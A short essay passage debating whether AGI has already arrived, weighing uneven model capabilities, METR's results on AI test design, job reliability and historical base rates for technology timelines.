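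The best evidence against this view comes from the same models that support it. OpenAI's Noam Brown described GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as surpassing top human intelligence in some domains. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but finds it bad at working out what the user wanted. A person with such uneven abilities would be very strange, so the question of whether the model is "as intelligent as a human" has no simple answer.

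AGI, defined here as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, does not yet exist. Such a system could design a useful test of AI, and METR's evidence indicates that no model can. Most jobs also consist of projects lasting weeks or years, and 80,000 Hours considers present systems too unreliable for work of that length. Under a looser definition, such as Chen's, it is reasonable to say that AGI has arrived.

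If AGI has already arrived, the commenter's premise is false, because people now have experience of developing it, though only from one case. Nobody can name the day it arrived, which supports Korzekwa's concession that AI might never have a clear "first version". It came about 70 years after the Dartmouth workshop, close to the 75-year median for Davidson's successful technologies. On his central assumptions, the chance of it coming that soon was about 19 per cent. It also left most jobs in place, at least at first.

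A forecaster cannot use this case to predict when the stricter kind of AGI will arrive without again assuming that the two are alike. Current systems learn quickly where a computer can mark their answers, but they fall short of the stricter definition mostly on work that a computer cannot mark. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 has years of direct measurements of the first kind of work. METR has begun to collect results on the second kind, and the first was a score of zero useful designs.
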